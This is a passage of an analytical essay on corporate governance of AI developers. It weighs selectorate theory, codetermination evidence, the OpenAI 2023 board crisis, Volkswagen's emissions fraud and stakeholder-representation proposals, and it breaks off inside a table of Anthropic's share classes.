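From the mid-1990s, India reserved a third of village council headships for women, choosing the councils at random, without changing who could vote. For *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo surveyed 265 councils in the states of West Bengal and Rajasthan. They inferred what men and women each wanted from the requests villagers had brought to their councils.

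In both states, women asked for drinking water more often than men did, and councils with reserved headships invested more in it. Villages under those councils in West Bengal had an average of about 24 new or repaired water facilities, against 15 elsewhere. Reserved councils also invested more in roads in West Bengal, where women asked for them more often than men did, but less in Rajasthan, where women asked for them less often. If women were simply better or worse administrators than men, that difference between the states would be hard to explain.

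Selectorate theory would not have predicted this change, because the same villagers voted and a head needed the support of about as many of them as before. The reservations also moved to other villages at later elections, so a woman who won a reserved post couldn't count on keeping it. The change seems to have come mostly from the head's own preferences and little from fear of losing office.

A reserved office does not necessarily help every disadvantaged group. In *Impact of Political Reservations in West Bengal Local Governments on Anti-Poverty Targeting*, Pranab Bardhan, Dilip Mookherjee and Monica Parra Torrado (2010) studied anti-poverty programmes in 89 West Bengal villages. Reserving the post of council head for a woman did not improve how councils directed benefits to poor households. It also reduced the share of benefits within villages that went to the castes and tribes Indian law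 recognises as disadvantaged.

The Indian result is also easy to overgeneralize, because the reserved post was the most powerful one on the council. A separate quota already gave women at least a third of the ordinary seats, whether or not the headship was reserved. Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore measured the effect of adding a female head to a council that already included many women. Their comparison doesn't estimate the effect of the ordinary seats, but it shows that spending matched women's requests more closely with a female head than with those seats alone.

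This evidence applies even less to advisory bodies. In all three reforms, people gained the power to help defeat a politician or to run the council themselves. None of the studies includes a place where a group gained only the right to be heard, so Miller's and Fujiwara's results do not support a council of users that can only comment on a release. The American case is weak evidence against such a council. Women's organisations had campaigned for child welfare for years before suffrage, but health spending jumped once their members could vote. Their campaigns were not formal consultation, though, and an official duty to reply to them might have made some difference.

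## Where the theory fits a private company and where it fails

A chief executive can lose office much as a head of government can. *Holding On To Power* (2024), an extract reprinted from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's book *The Dictator's Handbook*, applies selectorate theory to companies and divides the people around a chief executive into three groups. The first is small shareholders, who can number in the millions at a listed company and are interchangeable from the leader's point of view. The second is a much smaller number of large shareholders, who have real influence. The third is the winning coalition, which is often no more than 10 to 15 people, mostly directors and senior managers.

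| Term in the theory | In a government | In a listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | President or prime minister | Chief executive |
| Selectorate (S) | Everyone with a part in choosing the leader | Shareholders, above all the large ones |
| Winning coalition (W) | The voters or officials the leader needs | Directors and a few senior managers |
| Private goods | Bribes, monopolies, jobs for relatives | Salaries, fees, perks |
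| Public goods | Defence, fair courts | Dividends, growth in the company's market value |

The last row is the weak one, because dividends are not true public goods. *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2004) acknowledges this and uses the term for convenience, since every share receives the same amount. The "public" in this version of the theory is the company's owners, so a translator who loses work to a chatbot gets nothing from a higher share price unless she owns shares.

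### What the theory explains about companies

The main example is the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. When Carly Fiorina became its chief executive in 1999, the board had 14 members, including three relatives of the founders. By 2001 she had cut it to ten. She then announced a merger with a rival, Compaq, which went through despite a campaign against it by two of the founders' sons. After the merger, five of the 11 directors came from Compaq. Directors' pay roughly doubled in 2004, to between $200,000 and $220,000, while the dividend stayed the same. Fiorina seemed to have built a small, well-paid coalition of her own, but she had to step down in February 2005.

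Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute Fiorina's removal to the size of some directors' shareholdings. The share price had dropped from about $53 before her appointment to about $20, and no director's fee could make up for that loss on a large stake. The explanation is plausible, but they already knew the outcome. If she had kept her job, they could have explained that just as well by pointing to the directors' doubled fees.

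Their 2004 working paper is a better test. It covers 372 randomly chosen American listed companies and another 91 that the Securities and Exchange Commission had investigated for misreporting their finances. To estimate W, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith counted each company's officers and directors, and separately counted the officers who received stock options. Among companies with no fraud allegations, having three more coalition members was associated with a drop in private rewards from about 4% to about 3% of all rewards, and with a market value about 10% higher at the end of the year, given its value at the start.

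These figures compare different companies, and companies with large boards may differ in other ways. When the two authors compared each company with itself in other years, the link between board size and performance weakened. They attribute this to short records, which averaged 3.2 years, and to boards that hardly changed in that time. They also cite research by David Yermack that found lower company values where boards were larger.

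According to the paper, a chief executive who depends on a larger coalition is also easier to remove after a bad year, so she has more reason to hide poor results. In the paper's main model, companies with larger coalitions were more likely to face fraud allegations within two years. Before the alleged frauds, these companies had paid their insiders less than the model predicted, which suggests that managers lied more often to keep their jobs than to get rich. By the same logic, a developer's chief executive who answered to more people would have a stronger motive to run safety tests, but also to conceal bad results.

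The fraud results don't all fit the theory. A larger selectorate should make a leader safer and more honest, but the risk of fraud was higher at companies with more shares outstanding, which is one of the paper's measures of selectorate size. That may only be because big companies attract more investigations.

The estimates for outside directors matter more for proposals to put stakeholders on boards. Adding an outside director raises both the total number of officers and directors, which is associated with more fraud, and the number of outsiders, which is associated with less. Combining the two estimates gives odds of fraud about 9% lower for each outside director added. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat outsiders as a sign of a smaller coalition, since the chief executive is less likely to need them. Outsiders may instead be better at catching fraud, in which case a stakeholder director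 could be useful without becoming an essential supporter.

A larger coalition also doesn't necessarily reduce total spending on private goods. In a 2011 talk about *The Dictator's Handbook*, Smith compared alleged bribes at two sports bodies. A vote on where to hold the football World Cup cost about $800,000, and a candidate needed 12 votes. A vote on the Olympics cost about $200,000, and a candidate needed about 55. Smith used the figures to argue for more voters, but they imply similar totals of about $9.6 million for football and $11 million for the Olympics. The larger group split its total into smaller bribes, as in the earlier illustration where supporters wanted a fixed share of spending on each good.

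### How a company differs from a state

Winning more votes in a democracy means winning over more people, but company votes are attached to shares, so a million new shareholders may add nothing to W if one person still holds a majority. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith recognise that a chief executive who effectively owns the company can't be expected to remove herself, so their account of a leader who fears removal no longer applies. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX are both in this position. *Corporate Disenfranchisement* (2026) finds a similar pattern over several centuries of company history, in which dominant interests adapted to each reform and ordinary shareholders kept formal rights that gave them little influence.

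Investors and customers can also leave a company far more easily than citizens can leave a country. This gives customers some power without a vote, because the company loses revenue when they leave, but it gives none to people who never bought the product. Leaving can also make the remaining electorate worse, because a shareholder who objects to a dangerous product can sell her shares, probably to someone who minds less.

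The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe a related problem. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies it to AI developers. Suppose a bidder offers a good price for a company and plans to raise profits by polluting more. A shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent the damage, and would gain $50 by selling. If her decision has one chance in 10,000 of settling the outcome, she weighs the damage at only ten cents against the $50, and sells. Spreading votes among more people makes this worse, because each of them feels less responsible for the result.

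The basic model takes the leader's budget as given, so it leaves out the power of anyone who supplies that budget. This assumption fits a company less well than a government that can tax people without their consent, or a ruler with enough oil to hardly need a productive population. A company has to raise its money from customers, investors and lenders who can refuse. The omission is serious for AI developers, which need scarce engineers and huge amounts of computing power and often get both by giving away part of their future profits.

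Company law also limits what a chief executive can offer her supporters. A director who sold his loyalty to the highest bidder, as a general in a dictatorship might, would breach a legal duty. Disclosure rules also make it hard to replace hostile directors quietly, as Fiorina found. But directors' legal duties mostly protect shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that even at a public benefit corporation, the other people the company affects cannot sue if directors neglect their interests. Shareholders can sue, but courts seldom question a business decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. The law therefore allows directors to protect outsiders but does little to require it.

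### Why stakes matter more than numbers

The greatest difficulty is that most of the people an AI developer could harm are outside its selectorate. In a large democracy, the winning coalition may contain millions of people who breathe the same air and use the same courts as everyone else, so a policy that helps them will often help the rest. Shareholders have no such shared interests with the people a model harms. If a company goes from a hundred shareholders to ten million, its chief executive has more reason to raise the share price, and she may do that by releasing the model sooner.

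Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares a roving bandit, who steals what he can and moves on, with a stationary one, who taxes the same people year after year. The stationary bandit gains when his subjects produce more, so he keeps the peace and pays for other public goods. Olson calls this stake in their output an encompassing interest. It depends on the bandit expecting to stay, since a ruler who expects a short tenure does better by confiscating. This is a reason to be cautious about making chief executives very easy to dismiss, because a leader who may be gone next year has little stake in harms that will appear in ten years.

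McGuire and Olson (1996) extend the idea to majorities in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. They prove that a ruling majority that earns market income takes less from others than an autocrat would. If the majority earns a large enough share of all income, it takes nothing and provides the ideal level of public goods.

A simplified example shows the mechanism. Suppose that a tax at rate t reduces output to 1 − t of its potential, and that the rulers keep the revenue. If they also earn a share F of market income, they receive

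F(1 − t)² + t(1 − t)

As long as F is below one half, this is largest when t = (1 − 2F)/(2 − 2F), regardless of the number of rulers. An autocrat with no market income sets the tax at 50%. Rulers who earn a quarter of all income set it at 33%, and rulers who earn half or more don't tax at all, because they would lose more from lower output than they would gain in revenue.

The same reasoning applies to the release of an AI model. Let B be the total benefit and H the total harm. A coalition that receives a share s of the benefit and bears a share h of the harm gains from the release when

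sB > hH

A coalition that receives a share s of the benefit and bears a share h of the harm will accept harm of up to s/h times the benefit. If it receives the whole benefit and bears a thousandth of the harm, it will approve the release unless the harm exceeds 1,000 times the benefit. For a benefit of $1 billion, it would accept up to $1 trillion of harm.

Adding a group to the coalition helps only if its share of the harm is larger than its share of the benefit. Suppose owners receive 60% of the benefit and bear 0.1% of the harm, employees receive 10% and bear 0.1%, and users receive 30% and bear 9.8%. Everyone else bears the remaining 90% of the harm.

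| People the chief executive must satisfy | Share of benefit (s) | Share of harm (h) | Harm accepted, as a multiple of benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Owners | 0.6 | 0.001 | 600 |
| Owners and employees | 0.7 | 0.002 | 350 |
| Owners, employees and users | 1.0 | 0.100 | 10 |
| All of these and everyone else harmed | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Users and everyone else harmed, without owners or employees | 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.3 |

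Including employees makes little difference, because they share in the gains and bear almost none of the harm. Including users makes a much larger difference, although the coalition still accepts harm worth ten times the benefit. Only a coalition of everyone affected approves exactly those releases that do more good than harm. The coalition in the last row, which excludes owners and employees, would block a release worth two or three times the harm it caused, because other people would receive most of the benefit.

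The arithmetic assumes that the coalition adds up its members' gains and losses, but a board that decides by majority vote need not. Three directors who speak for the people bearing 90% of the harm can still lose to seven who speak for the owners. A veto would protect those people, but unless the company compensated them, they would have reason to refuse any release that harmed them without benefiting them, however useful it was to others. A representative also adds to h only if she answers to the people who bear the harm, since twenty users on a council bear almost none of it themselves.

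Liability law can also change h without changing the coalition. If the law made owners pay for half of all harm, the owners in the table would accept harm only up to about 1.2 times the benefit. But a company can't pay more than it has, and a court may struggle to trace a particular harm to a particular model.

Controllers have some encompassing interest in avoiding a catastrophe, since it could kill them too. But they would run the same personal risk as everyone else for a far larger reward.

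The inequality may also overstate how selfish people are. *Total Governance* (Gramitto Ricci and Greenwood, 2025) argues that almost nobody consistently chooses profit over every other value, especially when the profit is small. A broad group of shareholders might therefore refuse to cause harm that they would never suffer. This argument is more convincing for someone with a few dollars of Alphabet stock in a pension than for an engineer whose shares could make her a millionaire.

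### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI gave its board the legal independence that such incentives seem to call for. A nonprofit controlled the whole organisation. It had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, held two of the six board seats. The other four, the smallest possible majority, were held by Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

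*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what happened next. On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. By November 18, according to press reports, the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees. But on November 19 Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, took over from Murati.

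On November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at the company. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. OpenAI announced a deal late on November 21, and both men had their jobs back by November 22. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat only later.

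The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but employees and Microsoft decided the outcome, although neither had a vote. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that Altman had once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. The employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft made that threat credible. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, so they could leave without much risk.

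Selectorate theory can explain Altman's reinstatement if the winning coalition (W) includes anyone who could ruin the organisation by leaving. If W includes only people with a formal part in choosing the leader, the theory wrongly predicts that he would stay out, because he had lost the support of everyone in W. But the broader definition makes W hard to measure in advance, especially for an outsider, since even the board seems not to have known who could ruin the organisation until they threatened to leave.

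People still disagree over what the dispute was about. One former director said the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. A source cited by Fan and Nguyen described a split between Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercial growth, and Sutskever and his allies, who favoured the nonprofit mission. But in its public statement, the board discussed Altman's candour and mentioned no particular danger. In their letter, the employees accused the board itself of undermining the mission and of lacking the competence to oversee the company. Those who signed it also rejected the charge that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

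*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* emphasises money, calling the employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders" because each supplied something OpenAI could not replace and stood to gain from its future profits. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of a planned purchase of employees' shares, and some considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024, valuing the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter describes its account as partly speculative.

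The signatures don't show why employees signed. An employee might have signed to protect her shares, out of loyalty to Altman, because she thought the board had behaved badly, or because she didn't want to stay after her colleagues left. Comparing employees with large and small shareholdings might help separate these motives, but about 96% of the staff signed, so there are very few non-signers to compare them with.

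The episode still poses a problem for the idea that a wider coalition protects the public. Hundreds of employees overruled four directors who had a legal duty to a public purpose. If those directors were right about Altman, the larger group removed a safeguard, as the inequality would predict for people with a high s and a low h. If they were wrong, the employees corrected a serious mistake. In either case, seats on the board would probably have helped the employees bring Altman back sooner. OpenAI has since given a foundation the power to appoint directors, but that power doesn't oblige engineers to stay. The engineers' leverage will last only as long as the company needs them.

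### Objections to answering to several groups

Even if a company included every affected group in its decisions, the groups might be unable to agree. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann has argued that shared control is costly when the people who share it have different interests. This helps explain why investors, who mostly want the same thing, own so many large companies.

Besides slowing meetings, broad representation can let whoever sets the order of the votes decide the result. Suppose employees, users and public members have equal votes on whether to release a model to everyone, release it only to vetted customers, or hold it back. Employees prefer those options in that order. Public members prefer vetted release, then holding back, then general release. Users dislike a release that excludes them, so they rank holding back first, general release second and vetted release last. General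 release then beats vetted release by two groups to one, vetted release beats holding back, and holding back beats general release. Because each option loses to one of the others, the result depends on the order of the votes. In most companies the chairman or chief executive would set that order.

Shareholders also disagree with one another. A founder who is already rich and a fund that must report every quarter may want very different things from the same company. A charter can also limit the problem by giving each group a say only over decisions that affect it badly, such as a veto for public members over releases above a certain level of risk. That leaves fewer decisions to fight over, although the company may argue that a particular release falls below that level.

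The economist Michael Jensen objected that managers who answer to several groups end up accountable to none. A manager who must balance everyone's interests can defend almost any decision as good for somebody, whereas a duty to maximise profit gives others a standard to judge her by. This is a strong argument against vague duties to balance interests, including the duty in a public benefit corporation. It is a weaker argument against giving a group the power to refuse consent or dismiss the manager, because she then has to satisfy that group, not just justify her decisions. She could still play the groups against each other, for example by offering employees more shares in return for their votes on safety.

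The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita doubt that companies' promises to stakeholders mean much. Executives whose jobs and pay depend on shareholders have little reason to keep such promises at shareholders' expense, and the promises may make governments less inclined to regulate. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, endorsed the idea that companies should serve all their stakeholders, but its statement gave stakeholders no vote and no right to sue. Bebchuk and Tallarita object to leaving stakeholders' interests to executives' discretion, so their criticism supports giving stakeholders rights they can enforce. It also supports regulation, and advocates of representation have to show that a vote inside the company would add something to a good law. Fan and Nguyen propose a law that would require AI startups to have a safety committee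 on the board. Unless the law also changed who chose the directors, such a committee would have the same weakness as the risk committees at Meta and Alphabet.

A company could also leave the coalition as it is and change what its members want. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers paying employees in shares whose number would rise if the company met its safety goals and fall if its models caused accidents. In the inequality, this would raise h for the people who prevailed in November 2023. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that had drifted from its mission could choose an easy measure. Such shares also usually pay out after about three years, so they would do little to discourage an engineer from work whose dangers might take decades to appear.

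## Board seats for workers and the public

Codetermination is the legal right of employees to elect some members of a company's board. In 2019, employees had this right in Norway and in 18 of the 28 European Union countries, according to *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025). Economists have studied the German version most closely, and it provides some of the best evidence on how company leaders act when people other than shareholders help choose them.

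### How the German system works

A large German company has an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The supervisory board often has to approve very large investments as well. Workers elect part of the supervisory board by secret ballot. Their share of the seats depends mainly on the company's size (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, *Labor in the Boardroom*, 2020).

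| Type of company | Workers' share of seats | If workers and shareholders disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 employees | Usually none | Shareholders decide |
| 501 to 2,000 employees | One third | Shareholders can outvote workers |
| More than 2,000 employees | One half | The chair, generally a shareholder representative, breaks the tie |
| Coal, mining and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees | One half | Neither side has a casting vote |

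The chair's casting vote gives shareholders more power than workers, even when each side has the same number of directors. If a board with ten directors from each side is deadlocked, the chair votes a second time and the shareholders win by 11 to ten. Workers can't prevent this by electing their own chair, because the shareholders' directors choose the chair alone if no candidate gets the support of two-thirds of the board. One of the workers' ten seats also goes to a representative of the managers.

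A chief executive may therefore need worker directors' votes, but only when the shareholder directors disagree. The ten worker directors then need just one shareholder director to join them to form a majority.

Worker directors have the same rights as other directors and the same duty to act in the interest of the whole company, even when the workforce wants them to vote otherwise. A worker director who thinks closing a factory would save the company may have to vote for the closure.

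A board seat also gives worker directors full access to the board's information. Most of them belong to a works council, which employees elect to deal with management over matters such as working hours and dismissals. They report that what they learn on the board about the company's position gives them an advantage in that work. Supervisory boards often vote unanimously, which could mean that worker directors win concessions before the vote or that they rarely object.

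### Wages, investment and profits

Some economists expected codetermination to ruin companies. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers would turn a company's assets into income for themselves. They expected investors to foresee this and stop providing capital, and wages eventually to fall too. Supporters expected worker directors to win higher pay for workers.

A German reform of 1994 provided a good test of both predictions. Until then, almost every stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. Parliament abolished the rule for small corporations founded on or after August 10, 1994, but kept it for existing ones. The date came from a last-minute political compromise, so founders had little chance to plan around it, and Jäger and colleagues found no sign that founders had delayed incorporating. The researchers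 compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. To check for differences due only to age, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

The corporations with worker directors paid comparable workers 0.4% to 2.3% more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The main estimates rule out a wage gain of more than about 4%. Workers' share of the company's income did not rise. Investment did not fall, and if anything these corporations had more fixed capital. Profitability did not clearly change, although the data did not include dividends.

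Advocates sometimes cite a much larger effect on investment. A 2020 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment*, reported that corporations with worker directors had 40% to 50% more long-term capital. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study, which used a different sample. In a more recent overview, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), Jäger and Schoefer say only that capital intensity was slightly higher, if anything. The German evidence is good grounds for rejecting Jensen and Meckling's prediction, but it doesn't establish that worker directors greatly increase investment.

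The evidence also comes mostly from small companies. Fewer than 7% of the corporations founded after the reform had reached 500 employees. The study compares boards where workers hold a third of the seats with boards where they hold none, so it doesn't estimate the effect of giving workers half the seats at a very large company.

Simple comparisons of companies with and without worker directors can be misleading, as Norway shows. In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) followed people who changed jobs between 2004 and 2014. Those who moved to a company with worker directors gained about 4% in wages compared with former colleagues who moved to one without. When a company's output fell by 10%, wages also fell less at companies with worker directors, by 0.2% compared with 0.9% at those without.

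But the worker directors don't seem to have caused either benefit. Norwegian employees gain a right to board seats when their company passes a certain size. The share of companies with worker directors jumps at that size, but wages don't. Wages also didn't change noticeably in the years after a company first gained worker directors. Companies with worker directors tend to be larger and more unionised. The benefits disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for size and unionisation.

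Finland had somewhat better results with a weaker right. In 1991 it gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils, mainly to improve communication. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compared companies above and below that size before and after the reform. It found that labour productivity rose and companies dismissed fewer people during a recession, but workers were no less likely to quit.

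Few Finnish workers got board seats. VoxEU's *Worker Representation, Worker Welfare and Firm Performance* reports a survey in which workers at about 15% of the companies covered had taken up board representation, and 40% had negotiated something else, such as regular meetings with top managers. The remaining 45% had no arrangement, mostly because the employer had opposed one. The productivity gain is therefore evidence for better communication more than for board votes. The survey also suggests that workers often won't use a right they have to claim for themselves.

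In France, where relations between employers and unions are much more hostile, a 2015 law required companies with at least 1,000 employees to put workers on their boards. Mina and colleagues found that fewer people left or lost their jobs and that companies used temporary contracts less, with no harm to company performance. Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025) report in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* that, under an earlier law from 2013, companies gave employee directors only limited access to board committees, where directors examine many decisions before the full board votes. A seat on an AI developer's board could likewise carry little influence if only a separate safety committee saw the test results.

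### Why the effects are small

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) offers three explanations for the small effects. Existing laws give workers little power, since united shareholders can almost always outvote them. Companies in these countries already consult their workers informally, even where the law doesn't require it. And strong unions, industry-wide wage agreements and labour laws may already have secured most of what worker directors would ask for. Jäger and colleagues consider the last explanation the most speculative, because worker directors don't seem to achieve more where wage agreements cover fewer people.

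The explanation that worker directors lack power would also apply to an American AI developer that gave workers three of its ten board seats. The other two explanations might not, because American companies have fewer unions and less of a tradition of consultation. Worker directors in America might achieve more than German ones because there is more left to achieve, or less because no union would train and support them.

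Worker directors may also agree with the shareholders. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* notes that they often defer to shareholder representatives, since workers benefit when the company does well. This motive would probably be stronger at an AI developer, where an engineer may own shares worth many times her salary, than at a German manufacturer, where a machinist mainly has a wage to protect.

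No country has given workers power equal to shareholders' across its whole economy. The nearest example is Germany's coal, mining and steel industries. Elsewhere, the evidence comes from companies where shareholders could outvote workers, so it can't rule out that a real veto for workers would have large effects, good or bad.

### Effects on people outside the company

Wages, job security, investment and profits mostly concern people who work for a company or own it. Worker directors could make a company's products safer or more dangerous without changing its wages. Studies that find no effect on wages therefore don't answer the main question about AI developers, which is whether worker directors would affect the safety of their products.

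*Works Councils and Environmental Investment* (2002) found a strong link in German data between active works councils and spending on the local environment. The link was strongest where the council took up environmental matters itself. But companies that already cared about pollution may also have had more active councils, and the data covered works councils rather than boards. Workers also often live near the factory, so cleaner air benefits them directly.

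Carbon emissions are a better comparison, because nearly all the harm falls on people outside the company. Böckler Impuls (2019), a newsletter from a foundation linked to German trade unions, describes Australian research that found that workplaces where employees took part in decisions did more to protect the environment. Workplaces did the most where joint committees of managers and workers had an explicit duty to consider environmental issues. This too is only a correlation, but it suggests that a charter should give worker directors specific responsibility for harm to outsiders. Otherwise, they are likely to spend their time on pay and working conditions.

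### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

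Few large companies have had broader representation than Volkswagen. Worker representatives held ten of the 20 seats on its supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony, where the company has its headquarters, held 20% of the shareholder votes and two more seats. Under a special law, building or moving a factory required approval from two-thirds of the board, so the worker directors could block it. Representatives of workers and of an elected government therefore held 12 of the 20 seats while the company deceived regulators about diesel emissions.

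Critics of codetermination argue that this majority helped cause the failure. Worker directors and the state government both cared most about local jobs, so a chief executive who protected those jobs could expect their support and little scrutiny of anything else. One case lends some weight to this argument. In 2007 a German court convicted Peter Hartz, Volkswagen's former head of personnel, over illegal payments to the leader of its works council, who also sat on the supervisory board. In selectorate theory, those payments would count as private goods for a necessary supporter.

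In the other episode, in April 2015, the chairman, Ferdinand Piëch, turned against the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. Piëch belonged to one of the two families that controlled the company. Wolfgang Porsche, from the other family, supported Winterkorn, so the owners were divided and the workers' votes mattered. The workers' leaders and the premier of Lower Saxony also backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned. Winterkorn stayed until the fraud became public five months later. The directors who supported him chose to keep him in charge, but they weren't choosing to protect the fraud, because the dispute was not publicly about emissions.

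Other factors better explain how the fraud began. According to Volkswagen's guilty plea, it started in about 2006, when employees realised that they could not design a diesel engine that met strict new American limits and would also sell well. They hid the software from regulators, and a board that met a few times a year had little chance of finding it. The owners' directors didn't stop the fraud either, although the families had a fortune at stake. In 1998 Caterpillar and Cummins, which had no worker directors, were among seven truck-engine makers that settled American claims that their software relaxed pollution controls on the highway. Hundreds of other German companies also divide their boards equally, so that division can't explain what was unusual about Volkswagen.

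Representation probably did not cause the fraud, but it gave outsiders no visible protection from it. This fits the earlier comparison of benefits and harms. Workers and Lower Saxony received wages and tax revenue from each car sold, while most of the people who breathed the exhaust lived elsewhere. A public director protects the public that chooses her, which may not be the public at risk. Lower Saxony's directors answered to an elected government, but people in Los Angeles had no vote there.

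The Volkswagen case also weakens the argument that worker directors will hear about dangers before other directors do. The engineers who knew about the software were employees, but they had their own reasons to keep it secret. An AI developer's safety staff might be more willing to talk, especially if they had objected to a release and their managers had overruled them.

### Proposals for AI developers

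Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants members of the public on the boards of AI companies. The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies* quotes his argument that an "inclusive set of people" should be able to see what is happening and act differently from regulators. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't specify how many seats the public would have or who would fill them. If shareholders elected the public director at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg would choose that person, because he controls most of the votes.

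Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist, proposes a much stronger right for workers. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), she argues that regulators will always learn less about AI, and learn it later, than the people who build it. She considers whistleblower protection insufficient because it leaves decisions with investors. She would give each company a second chamber, representing its workers, alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would jointly elect top managers, and either could veto the company's main strategic decisions. Unlike German worker directors, the workers' chamber could not be overruled by a casting vote.

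Ferreras compares a company under shareholder control to a Britain with a House of Lords but no House of Commons. The comparison is weaker for AI than for most industries, because a workers' chamber would represent the people who make a model but leave out nearly everyone it affects. She expects workers to bring society's ethical concerns into the company, but they may side with the chief executive against directors who have a duty to the public, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023. Workers with valuable shares could also use a veto against caution by blocking a decision to withhold a finished model, if that counts as a strategic decision.

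Her argument about knowledge is more persuasive. In a theoretical model by Lyon-Caen, a board chooses between a safe long-term project and a risky short-term one, and employee directors make the company more valuable only if they bring enough information. Workers at AI developers would probably meet that condition. But a more valuable company is not necessarily safer for outsiders, and a well-informed chamber could still vote to take a profitable risk.

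*Shared Code*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, offers companies several options. One is a special class of shares for employees. It cites the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which in 2021 gave employees' shares ten times as many votes as ordinary ones. Another is a rotating council of experts and members of the public, which might hold a board seat. An outside organisation could also hold a golden share, which would let it block specific violations of the company's mission.

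| Proposal | Who selects the representatives | Whether shareholders can outvote them |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio's public directors | Not settled | Yes, if they hold a minority of seats |
| Ferreras's second chamber | Workers | No |
| Employee share class | Employees who hold the shares | Yes, until employees have a majority of votes |
| Council with a board seat | Depends on the council's rules | Yes |
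| Golden share | The outside organisation | No, on the listed violations |

The share class has the same weakness as other votes attached to shares, because it gives the most power to the employees who would gain most from a release. If it also covers founders who still work for the company, it could strengthen the people it was meant to restrain. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that employees can't always be relied on to serve the public when large sums are at stake. It also praises German codetermination for increasing capital investment. If that effect carried over to AI developers, they would have more data centres and might release models sooner.

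The golden share looks like the most useful of these options for outsiders, because its holder needs no stake in the company's profits and can't be outvoted on the matters the share covers. Its value depends on how precisely the charter defines a violation. A right to block any release that has failed a named safety test would be much easier to use than a right to block releases that "harm humanity", because people would keep arguing over what counts as harm.

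### What a director may tell the people she represents

A director may be unable to tell the people who chose her what she has learned. German law holds worker directors to the same duty of confidentiality as shareholders' directors, and revealing a company secret can be a crime. The Stock Corporation Act does let directors who represent a public authority, such as Lower Saxony's at Volkswagen, report to that authority, but the officials who read their reports must keep the company's secrets.

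The three AI proposals leave this problem largely unsolved. Ferreras quotes an open letter in which AI workers complain that confidentiality agreements prevent them from speaking publicly about risks. Members of her second chamber would learn more secrets than those workers, and a company would presumably want them to stay silent too. A public director would face a harder problem, because the public has no meeting or works council where a director could report in private.

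A company could adapt the German exception in its charter by allowing a public director to report to a stakeholder council, whose members would also have to protect trade secrets. The charter could list facts that the council had a right to publish, such as the failure of a safety test before a release. Without a clause like this, a public director who resigned in protest after losing a vote on a dangerous release might not be free to explain why.

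## Trusts and foundations that appoint directors for the public's benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to bring outsiders' interests into the boardroom without giving the public a vote. Each has a separate body that chooses directors and has a duty to do so for humanity's benefit. Anthropic's is a trust with places for five trustees, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit foundation.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

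Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an investor document from that October, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
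| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of the trust's directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
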